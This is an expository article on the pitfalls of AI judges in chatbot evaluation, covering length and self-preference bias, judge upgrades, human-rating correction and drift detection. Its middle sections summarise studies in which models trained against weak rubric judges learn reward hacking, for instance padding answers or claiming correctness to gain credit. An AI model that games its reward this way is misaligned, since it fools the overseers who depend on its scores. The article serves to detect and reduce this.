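An AI judge's preference for its own model family mostly cancels when both answers in a comparison come from the model in training, because it helps both about equally. It doesn't cancel when the team compares its model with a competitor's or with human-written references. A team that uses its own older model as the judge will probably overstate the new model's lead in those comparisons.

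### When a constant bias does no harm

Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points for every 100 words in an answer, even if those words don't improve it. In the invented three-round example, the model's true mean quality rose from 4.0 to 4.8 and then 5.4. The table shows the scores this judge would give.

| What happened | True mean quality | Mean length in words | Judge's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers improve and stay the same length | 4.0, 4.8, 5.4 | 200, 200, 200 | 4.6, 5.4, 6.0 |
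| Answers improve and get longer | 4.0, 4.8, 5.4 | 200, 300, 500 | 4.6, 5.7, 6.9 |
| Answers only get longer | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 200, 300, 500 | 4.6, 4.9, 5.5 |

In the first row, every score is 0.6 too high, but the judge still measures the gain of 1.4 correctly. In the second, it measures a gain of 2.3, and in the third, a gain of 0.9 for a model that hasn't improved. So a judge with a constant bias tracks progress accurately only if the model's answers don't change in the quality that the judge overrates.

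Rescoring the anchor items won't reveal the problem. The anchors never get longer, so the judge gives them the same scores each time, apart from noise.

If the team knew the figure of 0.3, it could subtract that amount. To estimate the figure, the team can have someone pad a few hundred answers with empty sentences and have the judge score both versions. Comparing the long and short answers the model happens to write isn't enough, because the long ones may really be better. But the team can only subtract a bias that somebody has thought to look for.

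### Why training finds the judge's mistakes

The danger grows when the judge's scores are the training signal. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise averages out over many answers, but the bias doesn't, and training rewards whatever the bias favors. If each extra 100 words of padding lowers an answer's true quality by 0.1 points and earns a bonus of 0.3 from the judge, the score still rises by 0.2. A model that adds 500 words gains a full point from the judge while its answers get half a point worse. Padding is also much easier to learn than getting the facts right.

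This is the same overoptimization, often called reward hacking, that affects reward models trained on human judgments. Sun, Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) demonstrated it in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, using a setup where they could measure the true goal. They let a large reward model stand in for human raters and defined quality as its score. They used it to label pairs of answers to 120,000 prompts, trained a second reward model on those labels, and then trained Llama 3 models against either the stand-in or the second reward model.

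The 70-billion-parameter Llama model beat its starting point in 85.7% of comparisons after training against the stand-in, but in only 52.9% after training against the learned reward model. In the second case, the learned reward kept rising during training while the stand-in's reward fell. The 85.7% is probably too high, because the researchers measured quality with the same stand-in, so the model's gains would include any from exploiting the stand-in's mistakes.

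Later studies found the same pattern with AI judges that check answers against rubrics, as the grader in OpenAI's HealthBench does. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model against either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three much stronger models checked the results. Every 25 training steps, they counted how many of the rubric items for which the model had just begun to earn credit were rejected by the whole panel.

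With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on most items, 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Its most common mistakes were simple, such as giving full credit when an answer met only one of two requirements. For example, a rubric for the painkiller question might ask for the correct dose and how to measure it, and the weak judge might accept an answer that gives only the dose.

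Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, followed a similar run on harder HealthBench questions. The training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. They note that a fixed bias in either judge would shift all its scores up or down, but couldn't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rose. They also acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the model's answers change. For example, a judge that penalizes padding more than people do would exaggerate the fall.

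In *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers earned credit by claiming to be correct. When an AI judge regraded them and had to quote supporting text, their mean score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42. By the 600th step of one run, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric gave the model nothing to learn from on those prompts.

Teams train against weak judges mainly because of cost. Training needs a score for every answer at every step, and the stronger judge in the study by Yang and colleagues cost 20 times as much. As a cheaper remedy, they left a random 30% to 50% of each rubric out of the reward at every step, so the model couldn't rely on any one item. This reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18.

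Even a strong judge can only apply the rubric it is given. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A team should therefore never measure progress with the judge it trains against. Collecting new human comparisons of the current model's answers in every round also gives people a chance to mark down tricks the judge has missed.

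### When the judge is weaker than the model

A frozen judge's ability stays fixed while the model it rates keeps improving, so the model may eventually make mistakes that the judge can't find. For example, a judge may give full marks to a subtly wrong proof if it can't follow the argument.

Norman and colleagues' results suggest that a team could miss this if it tested its judge only on easy questions. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot questions, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 for its agreement with people, close to the best judge's 0.51. On JudgeBench, whose items have objectively better answers, it ranked 20th with 0.28, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88.

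Scores that bunch at the top are another symptom. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that AI judges' ratings cluster near the top of the scale and often tie. Bunched scores may instead mean that the answers really have converged, so the team should also test the judge on some current answers to which people have added mistakes. If it scores the altered answers as highly as the originals, the team needs a better judge.

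Adding a second judge of the same kind may not help much. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, had AI judges decide whether an article supported its summary. Two reasoning models agreed with each other 89% of the time but matched the human labels only about 70% to 74% of the time. If each model had disagreed with the human labels independently of the other, they would have agreed with each other only about 60% of the time. They were probably making the same mistakes, although some of the human labels may have been wrong, since people agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

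### Replacing the judge

A new judge may restore the ability to tell good answers from bad ones, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals, including some that reviewers had found sound and some they had found flawed. The first column of numbers shows the change in the average score on ordinary proposals, and the second shows the gap between the judge's scores for sound and flawed ones, both in standard deviations.

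| Upgrade | Change in average score | Gap between sound and flawed proposals | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (may be chance) | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

Some of the changes in the top 30% are noise, because the same version of a model also picks somewhat different proposals when it scores them twice. Upgrading the model changed the top 30% by a further 12, 35 and 14 percentage points for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, respectively.

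Each upgrade needs a different response. The new Qwen was more lenient about weak, middling and strong proposals alike, so shifting its scores by a constant corrects most of the change in the average, but not the scores of individual proposals. The new Gemma was stricter about weak proposals and more lenient about strong ones, so no single constant works and the team has to rescore the old answers. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, so it shouldn't replace the old version. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a team that read only the comments wouldn't have noticed the problem.

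Zhang and Yang propose having the old and new judges score a small set of sound and flawed test items, using about 200 calls, before switching from one to the other. In this check, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4. On a larger set of ordinary proposals, the difference was 0.73, so a small test set can show the direction of a shift but get its size wrong.

A chatbot team that saved its answers from every round can have the new judge score all of them, an advantage it doesn't have with human raters. At Li's price for a strong judge, about $0.0016 per short item, scoring five rounds of 5,000 answers would cost about $40. The team then has a complete history on the new judge's scale and can check whether its earlier conclusions still hold. If the old and new judges disagree about which version of the model was best, people have to compare those versions, because neither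 judge can settle it.

### Correcting the judge with a sample of human ratings

A team can let the judge score everything and have people check a random sample in each round. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method for combining the two. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic formula:

estimate = judge's mean on all answers − average of (judge's score − human score) on the checked sample

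In round 3 of the example, where the answers improved and got longer, the judge gives the 5,000 answers a mean score of 6.9. Suppose people rate 300 of them, and the judge scores those 300 an average of 2.5 points higher than people do. Subtracting that gap gives 6.9 − 2.5 = 4.4, an estimate of the mean score people would have given all 5,000. This method is correct on average however biased the judge is, as long as the 300 are a random sample of the current round's answers. If the team had instead subtracted the 0.6-point gap it measured in round 1, it would have reported 6.3.

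The method saves only a modest amount of human work. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.8 for answer quality, 1.2 for the noise in human ratings, and 0.5 for the judge's errors. With 300 human ratings alone, the standard error is 0.083. Adding the judge's scores lowers it to 0.076, which is equivalent to collecting about 20% more ratings. If three people rate each of the 300 answers, the gain is equivalent to about 40% more ratings. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1.0, adding its scores this way makes the estimate worse than using human ratings alone. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a refined version, PPI++, that adjusts how much the judge's scores count.

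The same paper notes that most of these methods assume that the choice of what people rate doesn't depend on earlier ratings. An annotation tool that sends people more answers from whichever model is winning breaks that assumption, so a team using one needs a method designed for ratings collected that way.

### What a growing gap means

The estimate of 4.4 is still one point below the true quality of 5.4 because people in the example have become one point stricter. Correcting the judge to agree with today's raters brings their drift back into the scores. To remove that drift, the team also needs people to rate anchor items every round.

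| Round | Judge's mean | Human mean | Gap | Human rating of anchors | Gap after correcting for human drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The gap between the judge's ratings and people's ratings grew by 1.9 points over the three rounds. People's ratings of the anchors fell by 1.0 point, so human drift accounts for that much of the growth. The remaining 0.9 points come from the judge overrating longer answers, by 0.3 points per 100 words. A team that saw only the gap might retrain the raters or replace the judge, but either would fix only part of the problem.

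Both people and the judge should score the anchors, because the judge may have changed without the team's knowledge.

| Cause of a growing gap | People's ratings of the anchors | Judge's scores for the anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Raters have become stricter | Fall | Stay the same |
| The model exploits the judge's mistakes | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Both | Fall, but by less than the gap grows | Stay the same |
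| The judge has changed and become more lenient | Stay the same | Rise |

With 300 checked answers a round and the noise assumed above, the team has about an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3 increase in the gap. The chance is lower if individual raters shift by different amounts. If the gap has grown and the anchor results suggest exploitation, people should read the answers on which they and the judge disagree most, since those are likely to show what the model has learned to exploit.

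Li automated this check on the judge. The current judge regularly scores anchors that people have already rated. Those ratings are fixed, so if the gap between them and the judge's scores changes, the judge has changed. In simulations with real chatbot answers, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through, which raised most scores slightly, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one anchor judgment for every five new answers, the system detected the swap in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one anchor judgment for every 20 new answers, it detected the swap in only 4 of 60.

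Li also tested the common practice of running an ordinary significance test at the 5% level each time a new score arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, because each test adds another chance of error. A team that checks its dashboard daily therefore needs a sequential test, which keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit however often the team checks.

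Li's human ratings are fixed, so the system can't detect changes in people's standards, and Li warns that its conclusions become less reliable if those standards change. The anchors therefore need fresh human ratings as well.

The gap also can't reveal a mistake that people and the judge both make. In the study of spoken dialogue, people favored longer responses too, though less than AI judges did. If a chatbot's answers get longer and both people and the judge rate them higher for it, the gap will grow only by the difference between the two preferences. It won't show the preference they share, even if users would have preferred shorter answers.
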